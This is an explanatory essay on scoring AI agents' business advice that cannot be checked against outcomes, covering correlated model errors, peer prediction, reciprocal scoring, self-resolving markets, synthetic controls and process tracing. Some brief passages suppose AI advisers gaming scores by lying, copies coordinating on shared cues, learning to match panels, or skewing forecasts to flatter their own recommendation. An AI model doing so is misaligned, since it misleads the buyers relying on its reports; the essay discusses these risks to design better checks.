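Shared training data is a serious problem for any method that compares models with one another. Suppose five agents have all learned from the same business books that being first into a market is a lasting advantage, and this is wrong for kitchen equipment. The expert gives a 40% chance that the target will recommend moving fast. A source that makes the same mistake raises that to 80% and scores 0.69. A source that correctly recommends waiting lowers it to 20% and scores −0.69. The only agent that is right is therefore penalized, even though no agent is lying or colluding.

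*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that language models often choose the same wrong answer, and that this is more common among more accurate models. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

A panel of models therefore provides much less information than its size suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the errors of nine AI judges had an average correlation of 0.39, so the panel provided about as much information as 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), whereas nine independent judges would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), Hossain, Yousefi and Lim found that ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. The problem was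 worse among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

Buying models from different companies helps less than one might hope. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models both accept a false claim. If they accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the answer is

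both accept = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same false claim 4% of the time. With a correlation of 0.36, the average the researchers found between models from the same family in one of their tests, that rises to 9.8%. With 0.26, the average between models from different families, it is 8.2%. Reducing each model's error rate to 15% while keeping the correlation at 0.36 lowers it further, to 6.8%. In the actual test, pairing models from different families reduced shared acceptance of false claims only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and in another version it did not reduce it.

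*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports better results from using agreement. One model wrote 12 answers to each question, and the researchers used agreement among several models to choose the best. This beat the other selection methods on every benchmark with room to improve, and on one set of competition mathematics problems it did as well as choosing with the answer key. The paper attributes the success to the models making different errors. That is likely in mathematics, where there are many ways to get a wrong number, but less likely when the question is whether to enter Brazil, which has two answers and a lot of popular opinion behind each.

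A buyer can catch some shared errors on the day of delivery. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, exactly one of which was true. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and the buyer can detect it without knowing which claim is true. The payments company could ask each model, in separate conversations, whether the migration will take more than a year and whether it will take a year or less.

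In the worst case Gorbett and colleagues report, 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false, but the check could prove only that at least 11% were. It can't find consistent errors. If both models accept the claim that the migration will take less than a year and reject its opposite, they pass the check even if it takes three years.

### Whether to use peer prediction yet

Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for rewarding honest answers that nobody can verify, and concludes that he can't yet recommend them for science, policy or business. The evidence that they work is sparse and weak. He attributes this mainly to most of the methods being too complicated, since people can't respond to incentives they don't understand.

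In many experiments, researchers avoided the problem by telling people that honest answers would earn the most, without explaining the method. Lehmann calls this the "intimidation method", and it often works. In one experiment, people who had to donate part of their earnings gave 44%, while people who only had to say what they would give said 77%. Those told that a scoring system rewarded honesty said 47%. But this result shows the effect of the claim, and would probably have been the same without a scoring system. The claim may also be untrue, since honest answers earn the most only if other people are honest and the method's assumptions hold.

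This complaint only partly applies to AI models. In the training experiment, the model didn't have to understand the rules, because training adjusted it towards answers that scored well, and the expert only had to calculate probabilities. That experiment, which came out after Lehmann's review, is better evidence for peer prediction than most of the studies with people.

But participants who understand the rules can hurt the buyer. The online workers who understood their game lied to earn more. A capable model could do the same, and training could push it toward lying even if it never worked out the rules. Copies of one model can also coordinate much more easily than strangers in an image-labelling game. Given the same question, they may all rely on the same easy cue, such as the length of a document, without communicating.

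A buyer should test peer prediction on past decisions with known results before relying on it. The kitchen-equipment maker could collect 50 market entries by other firms, choosing cases that finished too recently to be in the models' training data, and give the agents only what each firm knew at the time. The firm shouldn't use peer-prediction scores to judge advice about Brazil unless the agents with the highest scores also judge these cases best. Even then, the scores are better for deciding which disagreements to investigate than for deciding which agent to believe.

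Giving the agents different evidence would also help. If one agent reads customs records, another interviews shopkeepers and a third studies competitors' accounts, each can add something the others don't know. Five agents that all read the same market report are much more likely to make the same mistake, even if they come from five different companies.

A buyer that can check some of the answers should score those against the truth rather than against one another. Lehmann notes that a proper scoring rule still encourages honesty when there is only a chance that an answer will be checked. Before deciding on the full migration, the payments company could ask its twenty advisers to forecast the error rate in each of ten small trial migrations, then run two of the trials, chosen at random, and pay the advisers according to how accurate their forecasts for those two were. The advisers wouldn't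 know in advance which two would be run, so they would have a reason to forecast all ten carefully.

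## Reciprocal scoring and markets that settle without an outcome

The payments company can check some of its advisers' forecasts by running trial migrations, but the kitchen-equipment maker can't check a forecast of what it would earn at home if it stayed out of Brazil. Once the firm has entered, nobody will observe that figure. Reciprocal scoring can score the forecast within weeks by comparing it with those of other skilled forecasters.

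### How reciprocal scoring works

Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, set out the procedure:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records on questions that have already resolved.
2. Split them into separate groups that can't communicate.
3. Ask everyone the same questions, and pay each forecaster more the closer she comes to the other group's median.

Reciprocal scoring is similar to output agreement, which tends to collect only common knowledge. Reciprocal scoring relies on the quality of the forecasters. If a forecaster believes that the other group is skilled and trying to be right, her best guess at the group's median forecast should also be her best guess at the truth.

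Reciprocal scoring can still fail if forecasters are lazy. In an example by Karger and colleagues, Anna, Bob and Charlie forecast how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. Each can say 0 without thinking, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three answers match. Agreeing on any of the three numbers is an equilibrium, because anyone who switches alone loses the prize.

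Suppose Anna always does careful research, and Bob and Charlie know that someone in the group does, even if they don't know who. If they also believe that careful research leads everyone to the same figure, 500 million is the only equilibrium left.

But one diligent forecaster is enough only because the prize requires all three answers to match. Suppose forecasters are instead paid for being close to the other team's median. If eleven members of a team of twelve say 0 and Anna says 500 million, the median is still 0, and the other team has no reason to do any work. Moving the median takes at least six diligent members.

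Paying for closeness to the mean would in theory solve this. With one Anna on each team, the mean would be about 42 million if everyone else said 0, so the others would do better to raise their answers. That would raise the mean again, and the process would stop only at 500 million. But a single extreme answer could then move the target, so Karger and colleagues use the median. They rely instead on recruiting people who care about their reputations and having them explain their reasoning to their teammates. To discourage friends on opposite teams from coordinating, they suggest keeping membership anonymous and using more than two teams.

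### Does it produce accurate forecasts?

In June 2021, Karger and colleagues tested the method on questions that would soon have answers. Their sample, after exclusions, was 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for 30 June, including COVID-19 cases, temperatures, share prices and the price of oil. They randomly assigned people to three groups. One group competed for $100 prizes based on how close their forecasts were to the actual results. Another competed for the same prizes based on how close their forecasts were to those of a panel of 17 superforecasters, who answered the same questions. A control group entered a lottery for the prizes.

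The table shows each group's median error, on a scale where 0 is the control group's average and lower is better.

| Group | Error of best guesses | Error across the full range |
|---|---|---|
| Scored against results (Brier) | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

Reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring against results on best guesses, and both clearly beat the control group. On the second measure, which also counts people's high and low estimates, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than scoring against results, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03).

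That second result may be weak evidence of accuracy. The measure adds up the squared distances between the actual result and five estimates, which range from one the forecaster thinks is almost certainly too low to one they think is almost certainly too high. Someone could improve their expected score by giving their best guess five times, so the measure rewards narrow ranges whether or not they are justified. On eight of the ten questions, the Brier group's typical range was narrower than the reciprocal group's.

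Lehmann's more serious objection is that this experiment didn't test mutual prediction. The participants predicted a separate panel of experts who probably knew more than they did, so they had good reason to treat the panel as a stand-in for the truth. Two groups of equals might not have good reason to treat each other that way. Skilled forecasters may also be better at colluding, and less willing to share something they think the other group doesn't know.

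The instructions may also have helped. Karger and colleagues told the reciprocal group that the best way to win was to be as accurate as possible. This resembles the "intimidation method", which often works on its own.

The experiment is still useful to a buyer who already trusts a panel and wants to score an adviser against it. Lehmann also describes a newer study by Atanasov and colleagues (2025), in which scoring people against a combination of others' forecasts improved their accuracy on unlikely events about as much as Brier scoring did. Neither result shows that two panels scored against each other will report honestly.

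### Forecasting the effects of COVID-19 policies

In their second study, Karger and colleagues did have two groups predict each other's forecasts. In August 2020, two teams of a dozen forecasters with excellent records estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 in 2020 and 2021. They then forecast deaths again, assuming the government immediately introduced one of eleven policies, such as a national mask mandate, or one of two bundles of policies. The difference between the two forecasts is the estimated effect of the policy.

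The teams worked separately for two weeks and ranked the policies in a similar order. The rank correlation was 0.83 for 2020 and 0.85 for the smaller set of policies they also assessed for 2021, where 1 would mean identical rankings. They expected the largest benefit from a bundle of a mask mandate, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order, which they thought would prevent about 48,000 deaths in 2020. Their estimates for the three measures separately add up to about 65,000, so they evidently thought the benefits would overlap.

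Later research supports part of the ranking. The forecasters put a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people second from bottom, and a European study found that restrictions on large gatherings were among the least effective measures. But the forecasters ranked the stay-at-home order as the best single policy, while several studies found only weak evidence for such orders. Karger and colleagues note that their hypothetical order was stricter than most real American ones. In Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15*, the blogger Scott Alexander suggests that the studies measured what an order adds to narrower restrictions, while the forecasters counted the order's whole effect.

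Alexander also explains why agreement with the research wouldn't prove much. When he looked into the question himself, he found what seemed to be the best paper and adopted its results. Forecasters on both teams could have done the same, and they would then agree with each other and with the paper even if the paper was wrong.

As a group, the forecasters greatly underestimated deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was about 280,000, and the actual number was just under 379,000. For 2021 they forecast about 110,000 and saw only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but deaths had reached almost 317,000 by the end of September. They may still have ranked the policies well. Payments depended only on the other team's median, so a forecaster who correctly predicted 379,000 deaths for 2020 would probably have earned less than one who predicted 280,000.

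Some forecasters adjusted their answers for this reason. In an anonymous survey afterwards, 7 of 19 admitted that they sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though they put the average difference at only 15%. All seven had used their own team's median as a guide to the other team's, even if they thought it was inaccurate. Three thought they might have information that the other team lacked, which is what a buyer of forecasts would most want to hear.

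### Markets that settle themselves

In a normal prediction market, people trade on an event and get paid once it happens or fails to happen. Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a version that never needs the outcome:

1. People give their forecasts one at a time, and each sees all the earlier ones.
2. After every forecast, the market closes with a small fixed probability, so nobody knows who will be last.
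3. The last forecast stands in for the truth, and the market pays people for moving the forecast towards it.
4. The last few people get a flat fee instead.

If someone changes the forecast from p to q and the last forecast is r, the payment is

r × ln(q/p) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Suppose an engineer at the payments company knows that the new database loses records under heavy load, and raises the forecast chance of failure from 40% to 60%. She earns 0.24 if the last forecast is 80% and loses 0.16 if it is 30%. She would earn nothing by repeating the 40% forecast.

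The last forecaster is a sensible reference because she has seen every earlier forecast and has information of her own. But those forecasts include the engineer's, so the engineer could exaggerate to influence her. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that exaggerating stops being worthwhile if enough people with fresh, independent information forecast between the two.

The number of later forecasters needed can be large. If each person has a clue that points the right way 80% of the time, the formula shows that 21 later forecasters are enough to keep a false report from shifting the expected last forecast by more than one percentage point. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149. The formula gives an upper limit, so fewer may be enough, but a company that wanted to score 20 forecasts based on these weaker clues would have to plan for about 170 participants.

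Everyone must also start from the same beliefs, and their clues must be independent of each other given the truth. Even then, honesty is only one equilibrium. *Carroll Mechanisms*, a January 2026 paper, calls the last trader "extremely powerful", but that power is hard to exploit because the market ends at random and hardly anyone can expect to be last.

Srinivasan and colleagues call for experiments, but none on this design seems to have appeared since. The closest thing to a field test is a market Lehmann describes, in which psychologists bet on whether published studies would replicate. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid out at the final prices. The market's predictions turned out to be correct for 75% of the studies, but the traders had expected to be paid according to real results. They might have behaved differently if they had known that no results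 would count.

Newer designs are also untested. *Collective intelligence in science* (2026) proposes a play-money market that picks the winning side at random, with a probability equal to the final price. *Evidence Markets* (Hossain, Andrade and colleagues, 2026) describes a market that pays people to submit evidence as well as forecasts, and settles according to how much of the evidence supports each answer. This suits a question such as which of two AI models is better at a task, because each piece of evidence can be a test question that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. It suits the Brazilian venture less well, since nobody can yet submit evidence of how competitors will respond.

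### When the panel is wrong

All these methods reward people for matching a panel even when the panel is wrong, as superforecasters were about recent AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts were also too cautious, but less so. For example, superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies had passed $100 billion by July. A buyer who scored the experts against a panel of superforecasters would have penalised them for being more accurate than the panel.

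The error looks even larger in mathematics. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI only a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize problem that year. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September, though formal validation could take several years.

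Suppose one forecaster had said 60%. Her penalty, measured as squared distance from the panel's forecast, would have been 0.30, while someone who copied the panel would have had none. If the September solution holds up, her penalty against the actual result would be 0.16 and the copier's would be 0.90.

A forecaster who cares about the truth for its own sake may resist the pull of the panel. The theory by Karger and colleagues allows for this. If she gives weight α to being right and weight π to the prize, her best report is

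(α × her own estimate + π × the median she expects) / (α + π)

If she cares nine times as much about the prize as about the truth, she will report 10.5% instead of 60%. A bigger prize encourages people to work harder, but it also gives those who disagree with the panel more reason to hide their disagreement. The theory avoids this conflict by assuming that everyone's information is independent and unbiased, so a forecaster's own estimate is also her best guess at the median.

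People can also be wrong about what their peers think. In *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), experts on AI research and policy guessed their group's median estimate of the probability of digital minds by 2040. Their average guess was 32%, but the median was 50%. If someone had paid them to match one another, they might all have reported about 32%, scored well, and given the buyer a figure that few of them believed.

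Skill at predicting other people's forecasts may still be a sign of good judgment. The 2022 tournament on threats to humanity asked participants to predict each other's forecasts. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the 20% of superforecasters who did this best put the risk of human extinction by 2100 at 0.4%, compared with 7% for the 20% who did it worst. The paper suggests that the first group may have understood the opposing arguments better. But people with conventional views can predict the median by assuming that others agree with them, so a good score may partly measure how conventional someone's views are.

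AI may be unusually hard to forecast, although Todd notes that forecasters have so far been right that it would have little effect on GDP and employment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for most benchmarks in 2025 were close to the actual results, though one was about 20 percentage points too low. But superforecasters earned their reputation mainly on other subjects, and it didn't carry over to AI. The kitchen-equipment maker should therefore choose a panel with a good record on market entry, not just on elections.

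### Panels made of copies of one model

Teams of superforecasters are slow and cost thousands of dollars, so many buyers will want to use AI panels instead, which is becoming more reasonable. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville, 2026) reports that AI agents probably now match skilled human forecasters on a standard benchmark. Alexander adds that about a year earlier, AI forecasters did significantly worse on questions about what would happen if something else happened first, the kind a strategy memo raises.

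A panel made of copies of one model has a further problem, because the copies may all miss the same fact. Karger and colleagues recognise that a forecaster may ignore a useful fact if she thinks the other team won't find it, but they answer that a large team probably will. If each of its 50 members has an independent 10% chance of finding the fact, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%.

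This is optimistic even for people, because whoever finds the fact must also convince about half the team before the median moves. The calculation fails for copies of one model. Suppose the model never looks in the right place for three-quarters of such facts, and each copy has a 40% chance of finding any of the rest. Each copy still finds 10% of the facts on average, but the panel misses about 75% of them, and adding another thousand copies would make almost no difference.

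Splitting the copies into two teams doesn't help either. Each copy can predict the other team well just by giving its own answer, so close agreement shows only that the model is consistent. If the adviser is also a copy, its memo will get a good score because the panel thinks the same way. A self-resolving market has the same weakness, because 149 copies that have read the same documents don't supply 149 independent clues.

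Using different models is better, but even models from different companies share many mistakes. Human and AI forecasters have also both underestimated AI progress. The buyer should include some people who know the market as well.

### Scoring a strategy memo

The kitchen-equipment maker could score its agent's memo on Brazil in about two weeks:

1. It turns the memo into numerical questions, including what the firm would earn over three years if it entered Brazil now and if it stayed at home. It adds some questions that will resolve within a few months.
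2. The agent answers all of them, and the firm locks the answers away.
3. The firm recruits two panels that include neither the agent nor copies of its model. It gives them the facts about the business, but not the memo's forecasts or recommendation.
4. It pays panel members for closeness to the other panel's median on the long-term questions, and for accuracy on the short-term ones.
5. It compares the agent's answers with the average of the two medians.

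Suppose the results are as follows.

| Three-year profit | Memo | Panel 1 | Panel 2 | Average of panels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter Brazil | $12 million | $10.5 million | $9.5 million | $10 million |
| Stay at home | $9 million | $11 million | $12 million | $11.5 million |
| Gain from entering | $3 million | −$0.5 million | −$2.5 million | −$1.5 million |

The memo is more optimistic than the panels about Brazil and more pessimistic about home. The gap is larger for home, the figure nobody could check against results, and the firm should ask the agent to explain it. If the agent says a large retailer is about to stop stocking the firm's products, the firm can check this and tell a few new forecasters. If their forecasts for home fall sharply, the agent knew something the panels didn't, and the low score was unfair. If the forecasts hardly change, the firm has a good reason to doubt the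 memo.

The firm should watch for several signs that the method is failing:

- The panels agree closely but get the short-term questions wrong, especially if their errors are all in the same direction.
- Their forecasts don't respond to the facts. The firm can test this by telling a spare panel that sales at home fell by a third last year. If its forecast for home is much the same, the forecasters are probably repeating a stock answer.
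- Paid forecasts differ from private beliefs. The firm can pay a few randomly chosen members a flat fee to say anonymously what they really think.
- Every forecaster cites the same one or two sources.
- The agent's scores against the panels improve from one memo to the next, but its forecasts of events that have resolved do not. It has then probably learned to predict the panels instead of the market.

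## Estimating what would have happened without the decision

A panel can give an opinion on what the kitchen-equipment maker would have earned by staying at home. After three years in Brazil, the firm can also look at evidence from similar firms that didn't make the move. But it followed the advice only once and has no control group, so it needs a substitute comparison to estimate how it would have done at home.

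### Why before-and-after comparisons fail

The firm earned $10 million in the three years before it entered Brazil and $12 million in the three years after. If it credits the advice with the extra $2 million, it assumes that profit would otherwise have stayed the same. It could assume instead that profit would have followed its earlier trend, but that trend wouldn't reflect a later recession, a new competitor or a jump in the price of steel.

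Abadie (2021), in *Using Synthetic Controls*, accepts that before-and-after comparisons measure large, immediate effects well, since little else has time to change. Over longer periods, the comparison mixes the decision's effect with the effects of other shocks, and most strategic advice takes years to produce results.

Firms also tend to seek advice at unusual times. Suppose a firm's yearly profit varies randomly around $3 million, and it hires an adviser after a year when it made only $2 million. It should expect to make about $3 million the next year even if it ignores the advice. An AI adviser that firms consult mainly when they are in trouble will therefore seem to help.

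### Building a comparison from similar firms

The kitchen-equipment maker could compare itself with one similar firm, but no single firm is likely to match it well. The synthetic control method, which Abadie and Javier Gardeazabal introduced in 2003, uses a weighted mix of several:

1. Collect several years of figures for the firm and for a pool of similar firms that didn't make the same decision.
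2. Find the weights that make the mix resemble the firm as closely as possible before the decision, both in profit and in other things that help predict profit. No weight can be negative, and they must add up to one.
3. Keep the weights fixed and compare the firm with the mix after the decision.

Suppose the pool contains 19 firms of about the same size, with ten years of earlier figures. The best match is 50% firm P, 30% firm Q and 20% firm R, and the other 16 get no weight. In the third year after the decision, P earns $4.2 million, Q $5.0 million and R $5.5 million. The estimate of what the kitchen-equipment maker would have earned that year is

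0.5 × 4.2 + 0.3 × 5.0 + 0.2 × 5.5 = $4.7 million

The table shows the last three years before the decision and the three years after it.

| Year | Firm's profit ($ million) | Profit of the mix ($ million) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 3.2 | 3.3 | −0.1 |
| 2 before | 3.3 | 3.2 | +0.1 |
| 1 before | 3.5 | 3.6 | −0.1 |
| 1 after | 3.7 | 4.0 | −0.3 |
| 2 after | 4.0 | 4.3 | −0.3 |
| 3 after | 4.3 | 4.7 | −0.4 |

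Over the three years after the decision, the firm earned $12 million and the mix earned $13 million. The estimated effect of the advice is therefore a $1 million loss, compared with a $2 million gain in the before-and-after comparison.

The gap could still be chance, so the firm repeats the whole procedure for each of the other 19 firms, pretending that each one had entered Brazil. For every firm it divides the typical gap after the decision by the typical gap before it, where "typical" means the square root of the average squared gap. If the kitchen-equipment maker's gaps were also about $0.1 million in the earlier years, its ratio is 0.34/0.1 = 3.4. The p-value is the share of firms whose ratio is at least that large:

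p = (number of firms with a ratio of 3.4 or more, including the firm itself) / 20

If three other firms also reach 3.4, p is 4/20, or 20%, and a gap like this is not unusual. If none does, p is 1/20, or 5%, which is the lowest possible value because the firm itself is always counted. With nine comparison firms the lowest possible value is 10%, and getting to 1% would require 99. But Abadie warns that when there are few years of earlier data, a large pool makes it easier to find a mix that matches the past by luck and then diverges.

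The p-value is a probability only if all 20 firms were equally likely to enter Brazil. In practice, firms have reasons for entering, so the p-value is better read as a measure of how unusual the gap is among similar firms.

### When the mix is a poor stand-in

One check is to pretend the decision happened earlier than it did. Abadie describes a study of how German reunification in 1990 affected West Germany's output per head. It compared West Germany with the mix of countries that best matched it, which was Austria (42%), the United States, Japan, Switzerland and the Netherlands. When the researchers moved the date back to 1980 and recalculated the weights, the new mix still tracked West Germany closely until 1990, and a gap opened only around the real date. The estimated effect also stayed negative when they dropped each of the five countries in turn.

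The kitchen-equipment maker can run the same checks, but several other things can go wrong:

- The effect may be too small. If similar firms often drift $1 million away from their own mixes, the firm can't detect a $1 million loss.
- The firm may be too unusual. No weighted average can match a firm that was more profitable than every firm in the pool, although a mix may still match its growth rate.
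- The decision may have affected the comparison firms. If the firm moved its best salespeople to Brazil, P and Q may have won some of its customers at home. Their profits then overstate what it would have earned by staying.
- People may have reacted early. If retailers heard about the plan a year ahead and began to look for other suppliers, the firm should count that year as part of the effect.

AI advice can also shrink the pool, which must leave out firms that made the same decision. If one popular model has advised the whole industry to enter Brazil, there may be few firms left, and those that ignored the advice may have had good reasons.

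### What Brexit cost

Economists have used synthetic control to estimate what Britain lost by voting in 2016 to leave the European Union. In *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025), Bloom, Bunn and colleagues compared Britain with a weighted average of other countries, drawn from a pool of 33, and set the weights using 41 quarters of data from before the referendum. Their synthetic Britain was 61.4% United States, 10.9% Estonia and 9.5% Greece, and five other countries made up the rest.

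Because the weights are sensitive to technical choices, Bloom and colleagues also tried four simpler ways of averaging the countries. By early 2025, Britain's GDP per head had grown 6% to 10% less than the comparison, depending on the method, with an average shortfall of 8%. When they repeated the synthetic control for every other country, Britain ranked last for GDP. If each of the 34 countries were equally likely to rank last, Britain would do so by chance about 3% of the time.

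The pandemic hit in the middle of the period, so Bloom and colleagues also compared about 7,000 British firms according to how much each had depended on the EU. These estimates were usually smaller than those from the first approach, and the two approaches together put the loss at 6% to 8% of GDP. Axios' *The cost of Brexit, 10 years later* (2026) reports that an update in June 2026 kept that range. The researchers narrowed their estimate of lost business investment from 12% to 18% down to 12% to 13%.

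Other estimates are very different. Deutsche Bank's own synthetic Britain gave a loss of about 4%, according to *A decade after Brexit, Britain weighs costs and gains* (Mealha, 2026). Federal Trust's *The Economic Impact of Brexit* (2025) points out that no loss appears if Britain is compared with France and Germany, or with the G7 average. Jessop, in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*, calls the mix of America, Estonia and Greece strange, and argues that a mix that fitted Britain before 2016 may not fit after a pandemic and an energy crisis. America had cheap energy, heavy government spending and an AI boom, none of which Britain would have gained by staying in the EU.

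That last objection is a good one, since the United States makes up most of the mix. But France and Germany are flawed comparisons too, because they trade heavily with Britain. Brexit probably hurt them as well, which would hide some of Britain's loss. We can be fairly confident that Britain lost output, but the amount could be 4% or 8%. A firm would usually have fewer years of data, noisier figures and competitors that don't publish their accounts. It might learn whether a decision was a disaster or a triumph, but would struggle to learn whether the decision earned back its cost.

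Even a rough estimate is useful for scoring forecasts. Around the time of the referendum, economists predicted on average that leaving would cost about 4% of GDP in the long run. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the loss was 4% to 6% after five years, so the forecasts were quite accurate over five years but underestimated the loss over ten. Similarly, the kitchen-equipment maker could compare its agent's forecast of profit at home with the $13 million from the mix. This would make it harder for an agent to make its own recommendation look better by forecasting too little profit at home.

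### Near misses

A firm that tried to do the same thing and narrowly failed is sometimes a better stand-in. *Winning by Losing* (Malmendier, Moretti and Peters, 2012) applies this idea to takeovers, using American contests from 1985 to 2012 in which at least two listed companies bid for the same target. The contests had 112 winners and 121 losers. Because the losers wanted the same company at the same time, they resembled the winners more closely than an average firm would.

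The researchers focused on the longer half of the contests, which lasted at least six months. In short contests, one bidder often had little chance, whereas in long ones the bidders often raised their offers several times and either could have won. Winners' and losers' share prices moved closely together for three years before these contests. Over the three years after the merger, the winners' shares did 24% worse than the losers'. The gap was 35% in contests that newspaper reports had confirmed, and 14% in a sample that included other countries.

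More familiar methods would not have shown this. The winners seemed to do slightly better than expected when compared with the stock market as a whole, though the difference could be due to chance. The share price reaction to a merger announcement, which investors often treat as an early indicator of the merger's value, didn't predict which mergers in this sample would turn out badly.

The result covers only contested mergers, in which the winner may have overpaid, and contests after 2000 showed no significant loss. The winners' operating cash flow kept pace with the losers', so the mergers may not have damaged the businesses themselves. Malmendier and colleagues suggest that debt may partly explain the loss, since the winners' net debt rose from 12% to 20% of their market value.

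The losing bidders may also have gained from the merger. If the merged company cut production and prices rose, its competitors would profit, and the gap between winner and losers would overstate the harm to the winner. Malmendier and colleagues reply that companies wouldn't fight so hard for a merger that mainly helped their rivals. But this assumes the bidders could judge whether a merger would benefit them, and the result gives us reason to doubt that.

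One near miss is also very weak evidence. The estimated effect was negative in 66% of contests, but the middle half of the estimates ranged from a 68% loss to a 13% gain. Suppose the kitchen-equipment maker narrowly beat a competitor to a contract with Brazil's largest distributor, and the competitor stayed in its home market. The firm should watch how that competitor does, but a fire at the competitor's factory could ruin the comparison. The firm would learn more from 50 similar near misses in its industry, but they would show how such contracts usually turn out, which may differ from how its own did.

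### Tracing the cause

When no comparable firm exists, a buyer can use process tracing, a method from history and political science, to work out which explanation best fits the details of the case. The buyer lists the rival explanations, writes down what evidence each would leave, and looks for evidence that would be likely under one and unlikely under the others.

Suppose sales at home fell after the kitchen-equipment maker entered Brazil. The venture may have taken engineers away from products for the home market, or the home market may have been shrinking anyway, in which case the firm would have lost those sales even if it had stayed out of Brazil. The fall in sales fits both explanations equally well, so the firm looks for other evidence to choose between them. It estimates how likely it would be to find each piece of evidence under each explanation.

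| Evidence | If Brazil took the engineers | If the market shrank | Odds for the first explanation if found | Odds if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff records show engineers moved to Brazilian products | 98% | 50% | × 2.0 | × 0.04 |
| Competitors' sales at home held steady | 75% | 15% | × 5.0 | × 0.29 |
| A retailer cancelled an order because a product was late | 20% | 1% | × 20 | × 0.81 |

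Each multiplier is a likelihood ratio, the probability of the finding under one explanation divided by its probability under the other. The staff records are what methodologists call a "hoop test". Finding that engineers moved supports the first explanation only a little, but if nobody moved, that explanation is almost certainly wrong. The cancelled order is a "smoking gun". Finding one would be strong evidence, but most firms wouldn't find one, so its absence hardly matters.

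Suppose the firm starts at even odds and finds that engineers moved, competitors' sales held steady and no retailer cancelled an order for this reason. The odds become 2.0 × 5.0 × 0.81, or about 8 to 1, which makes the first explanation about 89% likely.

The firm chose these probabilities itself, so it should write them down before it looks at the evidence. It should also check that the pieces of evidence are independent under each explanation. If two managers blame the engineers' absence but one heard it from the other, their accounts count as only one piece of evidence.

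An AI agent could search every email the firm sent in three years much faster than a person could, but 50,000 emails will probably include a complaint about a late product whichever explanation is right. If the chance of finding one is 95% under the first explanation and 80% under the second, the multiplier falls from 20 to about 1.2. The firm should decide in advance exactly what counts as a smoking gun, and shouldn't give the search to the agent that recommended Brazil.

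Even a thorough search usually shows only that the venture contributed to the fall in sales. It can't show whether the firm lost $200,000 or $2 million as a result, so it is more useful for explaining why a decision went wrong than for estimating the decision's value.

### Testing people's judgment in simulated worlds

A buyer may have to rely on someone's judgment of what would have happened. IARPA, a research agency that serves American intelligence, ran a programme called FOCUS to look for a way to test such judgments. The programme scored forecasters on simulated worlds, because the organisers could rerun these with one thing changed and see what happened.

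Such a test could be used to score business advisers. In a simulation, a firm cuts its prices and goes bankrupt. The advisers study its history, and one says the firm would have had a 70% chance of surviving if it had left its prices alone. The organisers then run the simulation 1,000 times without the price cut, varying the chance events, and the firm survives 450 times. The adviser's squared error is (0.70 − 0.45)², or about 0.06. This is fairer than most real scores because the organisers compare the forecast with the actual probability rather than with one lucky or unlucky result.

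Karger and colleagues report that superforecasters in IARPA's tournaments gave surprisingly well-calibrated forecasts on many subjects, including simulations of complex social systems. But a simulation contains only the causes its designers put in. An adviser could learn how simulated customers respond to price cuts and still misjudge how real customers in Brazil would respond. A buyer could sensibly use a simulation to rule out weak advisers, but shouldn't trust an adviser just because it does well in one.

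### Why conditional forecasts mislead

A buyer who asks for two forecasts, one if a decision goes ahead and one if it doesn't, can't always subtract one from the other to get the decision's effect. Karger and colleagues illustrate this with mask mandates. Governments are more likely to require masks when a pandemic is bad, so a forecaster who hears that there will be a mandate should expect more deaths, even if she is sure that masks save lives.

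Suppose a severe wave and a mild one are equally likely, and a mandate would prevent 10% of deaths in either.

| Wave | Chance of a mandate | Deaths without a mandate | Deaths with a mandate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 80% | 400,000 | 360,000 |
| Mild | 20% | 100,000 | 90,000 |

If there is a mandate, the wave has an 80% chance of being severe, so the forecast is 0.8 × 360,000 + 0.2 × 90,000 = 306,000 deaths. If there is no mandate, the chance is 20%, and the forecast is 0.2 × 400,000 + 0.8 × 100,000 = 160,000. Both forecasts are correct. A mandate would save 25,000 people on average, but subtracting the forecasts would suggest that it kills 146,000. Astral Codex Ten describes this as the endogeneity problem applied to the future instead of the past. Endogeneity means that the cause being studied depends on the outcome or on something related to it.

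The same thing can happen in a strategy memo. If the kitchen-equipment maker will enter Brazil only if the currency is stable and a good distributor signs, a forecast of profit "if we enter" assumes both conditions hold. Some of the predicted profit comes from those conditions and would disappear if the firm entered without them.

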